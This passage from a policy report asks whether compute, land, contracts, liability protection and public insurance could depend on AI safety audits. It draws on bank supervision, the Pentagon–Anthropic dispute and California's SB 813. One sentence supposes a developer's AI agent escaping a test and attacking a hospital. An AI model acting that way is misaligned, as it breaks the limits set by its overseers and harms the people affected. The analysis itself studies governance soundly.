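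The law requires the FDIC to recover the cost of a systemic risk exception from banks or their holding companies through a special assessment. FDIC's *Special Assessment Collection* estimated the cost of protecting uninsured depositors at the two banks at $16.7 billion as of September 2025. The FDIC based each banking group's charge on the uninsured deposits it reported at the end of 2022, exempting the first $5 billion. This left 114 groups to pay, and mergers later reduced the number to 110. By comparison, the country had 4,388 insured institutions in September 2025.

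The rate was 3.36 basis points a quarter for seven quarters. The FDIC cut it to 2.97 for the eighth, with payment due in March 2026, to avoid collecting more than it needed. A group with $25 billion of uninsured deposits paid on $20 billion of them, a total of about $53 million over the eight quarters. The final amount may still change. The loss estimate includes a $1.71 billion deposit that SVB's former parent company is suing for. The FDIC will deduct any excess from later premiums or send a final bill for any shortfall.

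This charge did not depend on ratings, so two banking groups with the same uninsured deposits paid the same amount even if examiners rated one a 1 and the other a 3. Banks paid more if they relied on the kind of deposit that ran, which ordinary premiums barely take into account. But the FDIC based the charge on deposits at a past date, so no bank could lower its bill by becoming safer. The charge can discourage this kind of funding only if banks expect a similar one after the next crisis.

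### Acting late or looking in the wrong place

The Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own supervision seven weeks after SVB failed. In the cover letter, Michael Barr, then the vice chair for supervision, called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement" and wrote that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. On this account, the examiners had the information but lacked urgency. The review partly blamed a policy change that had lowered supervisory standards, a conclusion that bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* found interesting but nebulous. The review also blamed the 2018 loosening of rules for midsize banks, while American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* instead blamed inflation and the Federal Reserve's own rate increases.

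Critics thought the examiners had been looking at the wrong things. Testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) compared their work to management consulting. It argued that tougher supervision or more rules would not be enough, and that examiners should instead focus on the core financial risks that caused SVB to fail.

The 31 open findings fit both accounts. They show that examiners saw serious weaknesses, but the most important finding can be easy to overlook in a long list. The first account seems right about SVB's poor governance and weak planning for a cash shortage, since supervisors documented both and then waited. The second is stronger on interest rates and the danger of a run. The inspector general found that supervisors had not examined the rate risk closely, and Gopalan and Granja found that supervisors across the banking system had similarly overlooked the risk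 from uninsured deposits. The Federal Reserve conceded in its own review that supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable SVB was.

If the main problem was delay, a rating can still work as a gate, but examiners need less freedom to postpone a downgrade. A rule could automatically lower a bank's management score when a serious finding stays open for more than a year. This would have affected SVB well before 2023. But examiners might then write up fewer problems, and banks would contest each one.

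If examiners focused on the wrong risks, faster downgrades would mostly have punished banks for the wrong faults. A gate would then need some measurements that don't depend on an examiner's judgment, such as unrecorded losses as a share of capital. SVB would have failed almost any version of that test by the end of 2022. But fixed measures tend to cover the risks that caused the last crisis. Most banks that failed between 2000 and 2023 had made bad loans, and a test for bond losses would have missed those banks. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended that supervisors of large banks assess both forward-looking risks and financial indicators.

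The 2026 proposal for CAMELS largely reflects the critics' account. But one of the factors it would delete is a bank's response to supervisors' recommendations, and SVB's 31 open findings would have counted most clearly against the bank under that factor.

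## Can state compute and contracts depend on AI safety audits?

A government could give computing power, land or contracts only to AI developers with good safety audits, much as the Federal Reserve gives primary credit only to financially sound banks. Very little public support works this way today. The closest US precedent was a January 2025 executive order that offered federal land to data centre builders if they accepted security rules and model evaluations. The next president revoked it six months later. In 2026 the Pentagon did roughly the opposite with its contracts, excluding a developer that had limited what the military could do with its models.

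### Public computing time

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers access to computers, data and AI models. The National Science Foundation (NSF) began piloting it in January 2024 with 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners. Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* reports a $35 million award for a centre to run it long term.

According to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* page, universities, non-profits and government bodies can apply for 12-month projects, but companies can apply only if they are start-ups or small businesses with federal grants. A frontier AI developer therefore can't use the programme to train its next model. The first call for projects, in 2024, favoured work on what the NAIRR Pilot called "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI". This rewarded safety research, which is different from checking whether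 the applicant's own lab is safe.

Britain's AI Research Resource and the European Union's AI factories also offer time on public supercomputers, mainly to researchers and smaller companies. The EU's planned gigafactories would be much larger and could train frontier models, so a safety condition would matter more there. None of these programmes appears to require an outside safety audit of the applicant.

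### The order of January 2025

The largest developers need land, electricity and permits more than they need time on a public supercomputer. Executive Order 14141, which President Biden signed on January 14, 2025, directed the Defense and Energy departments to look for at least three federal sites each where companies could build data centres for training the most advanced models. Winning bidders could lease a site and get faster permits, but they would have to pay all the costs, including market rent for the land, and buy enough new clean power to match the data centre's use hour by hour.

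The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), dealt with safety at two stages. Bidders had to submit a security plan, which was one of 16 things the departments would consider when they chose the winners. A bidder with mediocre security could still win on its financing or its engineers. The winners' leases would then include further duties:

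| Subject | What the tenant had to do | Who would set or check it |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Follow technical standards for protecting the site, its equipment and its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | The Commerce Department, through its standards agency and the AI Safety Institute there |
| Evaluations | Sign an agreement to cooperate in research and evaluations of the models' risks | The AI Safety Institute |
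| Repeated assessments | Work with the government on regular reviews of what the models meant for national security | Federal agencies |
| Investors | Report who was financing the work, and limit the role of anyone the government considered a security risk | The Secretaries of Defense and Energy |

The evaluations covered any model developed, modified, run or stored at the federal site. This included models trained on private land and then run at the site, but a developer could avoid the evaluations by doing both on private land.

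The security duty was a gate, since a company that refused it could not get the lease. The Defense Department also had a year to write stricter rules for protecting the computers on its sites, with "appropriate penalties" for violations. The Energy Department was supposed to impose much the same rules on its own sites.

The evaluation duty was weaker, because a tenant had to cooperate but did not have to achieve any particular result. Even if the institute had found that a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the listed lease terms would not have required the developer to stop training the model or give up the site. This would be like a bank examination that ended without a rating. The departments could also omit a lease term they thought was inconsistent with national defence or the public interest.

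### What replaced it

President Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, the day the White House published its AI Action Plan. Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) summarises the plan, which lists more than 90 federal actions. The Energy Department had not yet asked for bids, so it is unknown whether developers would have accepted the terms. If leases had already been signed, they would probably have kept their conditions. A statute would also have been harder to undo than the order was; the 1991 law behind today's bank premiums has lasted 35 years.

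The replacement is Executive Order 14318, which appears in the Federal Register's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). A data centre or supplier project can qualify for help in any of four ways:

- its sponsor commits at least $500 million;
- it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand;
- it protects national security;
- one of four cabinet secretaries designates it.

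The new order drops the old one's safety conditions, including the duty to let the government evaluate models. It also offers more support, because the Commerce Department can arrange loans, guarantees, grants and tax incentives as well as land and permits.

The Energy Department picked four sites for AI data centers in July 2025 and asked for bids that autumn. According to Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*, it would judge bids on technological readiness, finances and plans for getting permits. Sweetspot, which tracks federal tenders, notes that some security terms remain, including foreign ownership restrictions on tenants under one of the solicitations. But ownership restrictions don't test whether the models are safe.

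In July 2026 the Energy Department chose the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina for a data centre with 2 gigawatts of its own generation, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). The department also chose the investment firm Brookfield to develop a $100 billion complex at Paducah, Kentucky. Neither company trains frontier models. Brookfield was still talking to companies that might use the space when the Associated Press' *Energy Department to Turn Kentucky Uranium Plant into Data Center* (2026) appeared.

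This makes a safety condition harder to write. To audit the developer, the government has to require Brookfield to put the audit in its contracts with its customers. Brookfield would then have to enforce the condition against a customer whose rent it depends on. The 2025 order had a similar weakness, because it put the duty to sign the evaluation agreement on whoever owned or operated the data centre.

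The Army is also offering land at nine bases. The main condition reported in TechRadar's *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* is that a tenant must be able to restore power within an hour of a grid failure and keep it on for 14 days. Britain's AI Growth Zones also aim to remove obstacles to building data centres. The UK government presents the zones as a way to attract investment and strengthen national security.

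### Support in exchange for security

*Special Compute Zones*, from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, proposes a more explicit exchange in regions where companies could quickly build data centres of at least 5 gigawatts each. At Paducah's cost per gigawatt, a 5-gigawatt data centre would cost about $280 billion. The government would help finance new power plants and speed up permits. In return, AI and computing firms would have to invest in security and protect important AI technology from theft.

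The Institute for Progress (2025) made the same case in a submission to the government. It suggested federal land, where local governments have less control, and sites with nuclear plants or retired coal plants, which already have much of the equipment needed to deliver power. In the talk *Compute in America*, Datta added other possible benefits, including faster federal loans and priority for data centres in turbine orders.

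The argument for trading federal help for strong security is that such security is expensive, and a developer that pays for it alone falls behind its competitors. Suppose protection against foreign spies costs $500 million a year, and a new data centre would earn $5 billion a year before security costs. A developer that pays for the protection has $500 million a year less than its rivals to spend on chips. If federal help opens the data centre one year earlier, the developer gains $5 billion, enough to pay for ten years of security. *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, a short version of the proposal from rebuilding.tech, argues that the trade would make even "nation-state-grade" security a sensible commercial decision.

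The weakness is that the developer gets the $5 billion at the start, while the security costs continue for as long as the data centre runs. In the third year it could save $500 million by neglecting security, and the government could not take back the earlier permit. Bank premiums had a similar problem, because a premium already paid does not discourage a bank from taking a new risk. So the government would need a benefit that it could still withhold in later years. For instance, the developer could deposit $3 billion and get back $300 million after each good audit for ten years. But it would then lose only $300 million by failing an audit, less than the $500 million it would save by neglecting security. The deposit would have to be larger, or a failed audit would have to cost more than one year's share of it.

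The Energy Department could inspect the sites it owns, but it also wants the data centres to open on time. An outside auditor would have less reason to be lenient if it did not depend on the developer for future work. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) forecasts about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones from the Paducah project. Cancelling the lease would be such a severe penalty that a threat to do so over a missing access control would not be very believable. A daily fine, or a limit on which models the site may run, would be easier to use.

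Security is also only part of safety. It helps prevent theft of a dangerous model, but not the harm the developer might cause by releasing it. A gate to state support that covered both risks would need security inspections and model evaluations, and would have to specify the result a developer must reach.

CFG's *Special Compute Zones* proposes an EU regulation that would require member states to create zones with common rules on data centres, energy and security. Encompass' *Special Compute Zones* describes a single permit office with a legal deadline of 180 days. The benefit of these zones is mainly speed, so the state would again have little leverage once the data centre opens.

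A government could get longer-lasting influence by taking shares in a developer, as the Treasury did with banks in 2008. It could use its votes to insist on audits for as long as it held the shares. But the government would also profit when the developer released a product early, which could make it a less careful regulator.

### What federal buyers require

The US government also buys AI, and in April 2025 the White House budget office issued the main rules for how civilian agencies buy and use it. The rules set extra requirements for "high-impact" uses, in which an AI system's output is a main basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. An agency has to test such a system before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and provide human oversight. If the agency can't meet these requirements, it generally has to stop using the system.

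The purchasing rules also bar vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without permission, and they encourage contracts that make it easy to switch suppliers. In July 2025 Trump also required agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral. A vendor that breaks these contract terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay to remove its product.

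This last rule is a real gate based on how a developer builds its models, with a penalty for breach, but the criterion is political neutrality. The high-impact rules do concern safety, but mainly the safety of one use. A benefits office would have to test whether a model wrongly rejects claims, but would not have to check whether the developer protects the model from theft or what the developer's unreleased models can do. A safety audit used to decide contracts would have to cover the whole developer, much as a bank examination covers the whole bank.

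### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had supplied the US military before a dispute over the terms of use. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Anthropic rejected Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's request to drop these limits, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a summary of the dispute in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul.

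On March 3 Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. This meant that the Pentagon could also bar its contractors from using Claude in their work for it. Anthropic sued over both designations and won one of the cases:

| | Title 10 designation | Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts as a risk | An adversary | Any person |
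| Court | A federal district court in California | The federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, September 25, 2026 |
| Position in late November 2026 | Permanently blocked | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

The California judge found that Anthropic's products were no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The appeals court disagreed about the motive, concluding that the order resulted from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and had nothing to do with its public statements on AI safety (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). It also found that the Pentagon had skipped a mandatory procedure before the designation,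 but considered the error harmless.

Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence that persuaded the majority. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The Pentagon argued that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority thought this concern was reasonable. It also thought the law did not require hostile intent, though the dissenting judge disagreed on that point.

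According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after delivery. The court still upheld the designation, finding it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, arguing that the decision would let the government punish American companies for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive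 Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The court does not appear to have decided by late November.

The Pentagon hasn't softened its position. On November 20 its technology chief, Emil Michael, said on CNBC that Anthropic's models were "definitely" supply chain risks, because the company forbids uses such as weapons development (Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). According to Mondaq, however, contractors have to remove Claude only if a Pentagon contracting officer directs them to in writing.

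The dispute was about permitted uses, and no auditor had rated Anthropic's safety. A military buyer also has good reason to want a product that works when soldiers need it. But the dispute shows a problem with letting the buyer decide whether a developer is safe enough for a contract. A bank's examiner and owners both want the bank to survive, whereas a military buyer may see a developer's safeguard as a defect, so a safeguard that earned a good audit result could lose the developer a contract. It would help if a separate civilian body set the audit standard and published the results, and the buyer had to explain in writing why it ignored any result, good or bad.

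The appeals court's reading of FASCSA could also support a safety gate. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests the law could now apply to American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs. Since the law covers sabotage by "any person", the Pentagon could arguably exclude a developer whose security was so weak that a spy could tamper with its models.

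The case may also discourage candour. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) describes a brief that cites Anthropic's statements about the threats from frontier AI as a reason not to rehear the case. If a developer's warnings can count against it, other developers may say less about their own models. The 1991 Treasury study raised the same concern about bankers and examiners.

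### Who needs whom

Making state support conditional on a safety audit has little effect on a developer that doesn't need the support. America's largest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). They won't change how they train models in return for a few months on a university supercomputer.

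Electricity is harder to buy. RAND's *AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands* compared 12 military sites with 17 Energy Department sites and found that nearly all of them would need major new generation to run a 1-gigawatt data centre. This strengthens the case for offering help with power plants and permits. Land alone is a weaker offer, because tenants who have to build their own power supply may prefer private land with no conditions. Federal projects can also be slow, and the one at Paducah is not expected to be complete until 2031. RAND recommends that the government write formal guidelines on who is responsible for security in these partnerships, and those guidelines could include a duty to accept an audit.

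Contracts give the government limited leverage. Anthropic says its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Yet Adevărul reports that it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, while the designation was still in force. Losing a large customer hurts a company like this but comes nowhere near threatening its survival, so contracts alone probably couldn't persuade it to give up a very profitable model.

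The government may also need the developer's product. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. Officials faced a similar problem in 2009, when they would not let any of the 19 largest banking groups fail and so could not threaten them with closure. The government could buy from several developers, so that losing one does less damage, or it could use smaller penalties. If 10 percent of a $200 million contract depended on the audit, the government could withhold $20 million and keep using the product while the developer fixed the problem. A smaller penalty is easier to impose but may be too small to matter to the developer.

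A state racing a geopolitical rival may be unwilling to withhold support even after a very bad audit. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the federal sites would help "ensure the United States wins the A.I. race", and an official who believes this will hesitate to shut one down.

### Large firms and small ones

Safety conditions can also protect the largest developers from competition. If an audit costs $5 million, a company with $50 million in revenue spends 10 percent of its revenue on it, while a company with $50 billion spends 0.01 percent. A zone that accepts only clusters of 5 gigawatts or more would exclude almost every developer. If a good audit leads to cheaper power and bigger contracts, the firms that pass first can use the savings to extend their lead.

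The January 2025 order included measures meant to limit this. The departments had to choose at least one bid from a group of small or medium-sized organisations, if a qualified one applied and the choice served the public interest. They also had to offer such bidders technical help and consult the Attorney General about the effects on competition. Tenants had to plan how to offer spare computing power to start-ups on fair terms. These measures would have helped small firms get computing power, but they did not make security cheaper for a small firm that wanted its own site.

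A simpler remedy is to make the audit depend on what a developer's models can do. Bank supervisors similarly examine small, sound banks every 18 months instead of every 12. A start-up that adapts an existing model for accountants could get public computing time after a short security check, while a company training one of the most capable models would need a full audit. But a company's size would be a poor guide to how much checking it needs, because a small company can sometimes train a dangerous model, such as one specialised in biology.

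## Can legal protection and public insurance depend on AI safety audits?

Only lawmakers and courts can limit what even the richest AI developer owes to the people its models harm. A state could offer protection from lawsuits to developers that pass a safety audit and withdraw it from any that later fail. A building permit, by contrast, is hard to withdraw once the data centre is running. California considered offering such protection in 2025, but the law it passed in September 2026 gives audited developers very little in return.

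The state could also promise to pay part of the cost of an AI disaster and charge developers a premium, much as the FDIC charges banks. The main difficulty is setting the premium, because there have been too few AI disasters to show how often they happen.

### Ball's bargain

A safe harbour is a legal rule that limits liability for those who meet stated conditions. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed one for developers that volunteer for audits. Dean Ball was a fellow at Fathom, which the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names as the source of California's bill. He drew on an earlier paper by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, in which private regulators compete for customers under government licences. His own scheme works like this:

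- A government commission licenses several private certifiers, each of which writes its own technical standards for safety and security.
- A developer can choose a certifier, which audits it once a year.
- While the developer holds a certificate, nobody can sue it in tort (the law of injuries and damaged property) for harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
- The developer loses this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the certifier finds that it doesn't meet the standards.

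Suppose a criminal uses a model to write malware that shuts down a hospital's computers. The hospital could sue the criminal, but not the model's developer if the developer was certified. If the developer's own AI agent escaped from a test and attacked the hospital, the hospital could still sue the developer, because Ball leaves developers liable for harm from their own use of a model.

Ball argues that lawsuits are a bad way to control misuse. A fraud victim can't sue the phone company, and Ball thinks AI models will become just as basic to everything else people do. Courts usually ask whether a company could reasonably have foreseen the harm, but a developer can foresee almost any misuse of a general-purpose problem-solving machine. Lawyers also tend to sue whoever has the most money. Ball's example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built partly on a model from Anthropic. If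 a firm using Manus harmed someone, Anthropic would be the easiest target, however little it had to do with the harm. Only about half of the compensation in tort cases reaches the victims.

The comparison with phone companies seems weaker than the rest of the argument. An AI developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests and can monitor for suspicious use. Ball himself lists both safeguards among the tasks for which only the developer can take primary responsibility. If only the developer can prevent a harm cheaply, there is good reason to make it pay when it fails to do so.

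### How California's safe harbour shrank

SB 813 began in 2025 as something close to Ball's plan. The state's attorney general would have designated private certifiers for three-year terms. In April 2025, the law firm Pillsbury described the legal reward for certification as an affirmative defence, which a certified developer could use to defeat a claim for injury or property damage unless it had caused the harm through intentional misconduct. The drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that legislators replaced this defence with weaker protection, then removed that protection too.

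| Version | Legal effect of a certificate or audit | What the hospital would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| First version with certifiers, 2025 | Affirmative defence | Prove intentional misconduct |
| Later version, 2025 | Court presumes that the developer took reasonable care | Prove that it didn't |
| January 2026 | None stated | Prove its case as usual |
| Law signed September 9, 2026 | Audit is relevant evidence | Prove its case, while the court also considers the audit |

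Under the final text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency will designate some auditors as "independent verification organizations". An applicant must show that it has the expertise to assess AI risks and is independent of the companies it assesses. A developer may pay the auditor at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

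The law sets no level of safety that a model has to reach. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the agency considers existing standards when it decides whom to designate. The audits defined in the law check the internal controls a developer needs to comply with state law. For example, another California law requires large developers to publish and carry out a safety framework, so an auditor might check whether a developer follows its own framework. In mid-2026 the bill still required a state commission to write "advanced safety standards" for systems that go well beyond the legal minimum, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final law doesn't include that requirement either.

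Developers do not have to hire one of these auditors. If a developer hires one and someone later sues it over harm from its model, the fact that it was audited is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) says this phrase is unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

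The clause covers the fact that an audit took place, whatever the auditor found. A hospital's lawyers would presumably try to use a critical report against the developer. A developer that expects a bad report therefore has a reason not to ask for an audit, although the public would benefit most from an audit of such a company.

A rough calculation shows how much less attractive the bill became to developers. Suppose a developer expects one lawsuit for $50 million and has a 40 percent chance of losing it, so its expected loss is $20 million. An audit costs $5 million. The chances of losing after an audit are guesses.

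| Legal effect of the audit | Chance of losing | Average saving | Gain after paying for the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative defence | 2% | $19m | $14m |
| Presumption of reasonable care | 15% | $12.5m | $7.5m |
| Relevant evidence | 35% | $2.5m | −$2.5m |

On these numbers, the enacted law alone doesn't make the audit worthwhile. A developer might still want one to satisfy customers or investors, or because it expects California to require audits later. On September 18 Governor Gavin Newsom moved the deadline for the agency's designation criteria from January 2028 to May 2027. He also asked for recommendations on placing auditors inside frontier developers' offices and on a government-verified "kill switch" for their models.

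### Immunity in return for disclosure

The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would have given AI developers stronger legal protection without requiring an audit. The protection would have applied only when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, used an AI product to serve a client. If a doctor relied on a model that gave the wrong dose, the patient could sue the doctor but generally not the developer.

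The text of the U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025) required a developer to publish three things:

- a model card, describing the product's training data, test results, limits and safeguards;
- the model specification, meaning the instructions and guiding documents that shape how the model behaves;
- a clear account for professionals of how the product can fail and where they should use it.

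The developer also had to update these within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new way the product could fail. If it missed the deadline, it lost the immunity only for later harm that the delay caused. The immunity didn't cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), Lummis denied that this was "blanket immunity", and the limits on it are real. The bill doesn't appear to have moved since she introduced it.

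Disclosure costs less than an audit, and a court could judge it afterwards. But a developer could honestly publish poor test results and keep its immunity, so the bill rewarded honest disclosure more than safety. The results would then help only if the doctor acted on them, and disclosure does not always prompt action. Silicon Valley Bank, for example, had disclosed large bond losses by late 2022, but most of its uninsured depositors stayed until March 2023.

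The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models lowers a developer's risk of a penalty, but it doesn't protect the developer from lawsuits by people its models harm. A developer can follow the code to show regulators that it meets its duties under the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission takes commitments under the code into account when it sets fines.

### The federal bills of 2026

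Congress has mostly moved away from safe harbours. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft law that would make audits compulsory for the largest frontier developers. These developers would have to hire a licensed auditor every six months and could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day if they didn't comply, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft would also have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI.

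The two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, including third-party auditing. The bill would leave generally applicable state law in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), and that should include most of the law on injuries. SB 813 would probably survive too, since it doesn't oblige developers to do anything. On November 19, Trahan proposed letting states keep any law that protects people more than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

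Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill of March 2026 would increase developers' liability. According to *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (Stone, 2026), it would let people sue a developer for negligence, for breach of warranty and under strict liability, which applies however careful the developer was. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so any of these bills could look quite different in 2027.

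A law like Blackburn's could make an audit-based safe harbour more attractive. Protection from lawsuits is worth little to a developer that rarely loses them, and a developer will do more to get a certificate if it expects to pay more without one.

### Careless developers and lenient certifiers

A safe harbour can create moral hazard, just as deposit insurance can. Suppose a developer could prevent $50 million of harm from misuse by spending $20 million a year on better monitoring. If it had to pay for that harm, it would buy the monitoring. With a safe harbour, it would save $20 million by skipping the monitoring, unless its certifier required it. The certifier's standard therefore has to include every precaution that fear of lawsuits would have encouraged, even those that only the developer has thought of.

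Supporters can reply that this fear is weaker than the example assumes. Many victims never find out which model a criminal used, and most cases settle or fail before trial, so a developer might expect to pay only $10 million of the $50 million. It then wouldn't buy the monitoring even without a safe harbour, but a certifier could insist on it. On this view, the safe harbour replaces a weak incentive with a definite requirement, though this is an improvement only if the certifier is strict.

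Ball also suggests weaker versions. The full protection could stop at $500 million of property damage, for instance. Above that, the court could presume reasonable care, or the developer could have no special protection at all. The developer would then still have a financial reason to prevent the worst misuse. (Ball points out that somebody would have to estimate the damage before any lawsuit.)

Certifiers may be lenient, because developers choose and pay them. A certifier known for easy audits could attract the most business. Ball's proposal addresses this by letting the commission revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which ends the safe harbour for every developer it certified. If Companies A and B share a certifier and B's poorly checked model causes a disaster, A loses its protection too, so both have a reason to avoid a lenient certifier.

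This would work better with many small certifiers than with a few large ones. If one certifier covered three of the largest developers, revoking its licence would expose all three to lawsuits at once, and the commission might hesitate for the same reason officials in 2009 wouldn't let any of the largest banking groups fail. Company A also can't easily see how thoroughly the certifier checks Company B. The threat of revocation would also be much weaker if developers kept their protection for harm that had already happened.

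The commission could instead make developers change certifiers every year or two. Rotation would show which certifiers were lenient, as it did with federal and state bank examiners, and a certifier would have less to gain from pleasing a client it was about to lose. But each new certifier would need time to learn how the developer works.

### Losses that no company could pay

Liability also stops working when the harm exceeds the company's value. If a developer worth $100 billion causes a disaster that costs $1 trillion, the victims can recover at most a tenth of their losses. The developer's shareholders have no financial reason to care about the other $900 billion, like the owners of the gambling bank, who could lose only the $10 million they put in.

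Gabriel Weil, a law professor, suggested a way around this in 2024. Courts would award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, when a smaller accident shows that a developer risked something much worse. Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 percent chance of a $50 million accident and a 0.01 percent chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected cost of the disaster is $100 million (0.01 percent of $1 trillion). To make the developer bear that cost through the accident alone, a court would have to add $10 billion in punitive damages ($100 million divided by 1 percent) whenever the accident happened.

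*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) gives several reasons to doubt that this would work. Such awards might violate the US Constitution's guarantee of due process, since the punitive damages in the example are 200 times the victim's loss. The larger risk may not reliably come with smaller accidents. Judges and juries would also have to guess the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and if they guessed 0.1 percent instead of 0.01 percent, the award would be $100 billion. Trout also thinks developers might respond by spending more on lawyers than on safety.

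Weil also favours compulsory liability insurance, so that a developer can pay for at least some large losses. An insurer that has to cover those losses will want to know how careful the developer is. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, likewise expects insurers to model AI risks and encourage safer designs, though he doesn't think they can fully replace regulators.

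But insurers have to be willing to sell the cover. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) distinguishes policies that explicitly cover AI losses, policies that exclude them, and policies that do neither. In the last case, an insurer may have to pay for a loss it never priced. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI, written by the industry forms provider Verisk, to their general liability policies. The exclusions are optional, so two businesses using the same model can have different protection.

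*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* builds on older criteria for an insurable risk. These include that losses happen by chance, that the largest possible loss has a limit, and that the insurer doesn't know much less than the client. The risk of a chatbot misquoting a price to one customer meets these criteria fairly well. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon could do damage with no obvious limit, and its developer knows far more about the model than any insurer does.

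Some writers want the state to insure the largest losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that private insurers and the industry pay first and the government pay the rest. In return, the government could demand better security, more transparency or premiums. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that such a scheme may let companies keep the profits while the public bears the losses. It says that few scholars favour schemes funded entirely by the state, except where the government is closely involved in the risky activity or benefits directly from it. Data centres on federal land might be one such case.

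### Trout's insurance scheme

Trout wants the government to indemnify developers, meaning that it would pay for the disasters that private insurers can't cover. Any developer that trained a model above a certain size would have to join and would pay a fee for each training run. A government can't credibly promise to abandon the victims of a major disaster or let a critical industry collapse, so Trout argues that it is already insuring these risks without charging for them. US officials were in much the same position in March 2023, when they protected every depositor at two failed banks. (An indemnity is no help against human extinction, as Trout acknowledges, because nobody would be left to pay.)

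To set the fee, a government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do, and a yearly survey of experts would estimate the probabilities. The experts would include the developers themselves, since they know the most about their models. To get honest answers, Trout would pay respondents according to a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each respondent answers the question and also predicts how others will answer, and the method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

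score = ln(share who gave the answer ÷ share that respondents predicted)

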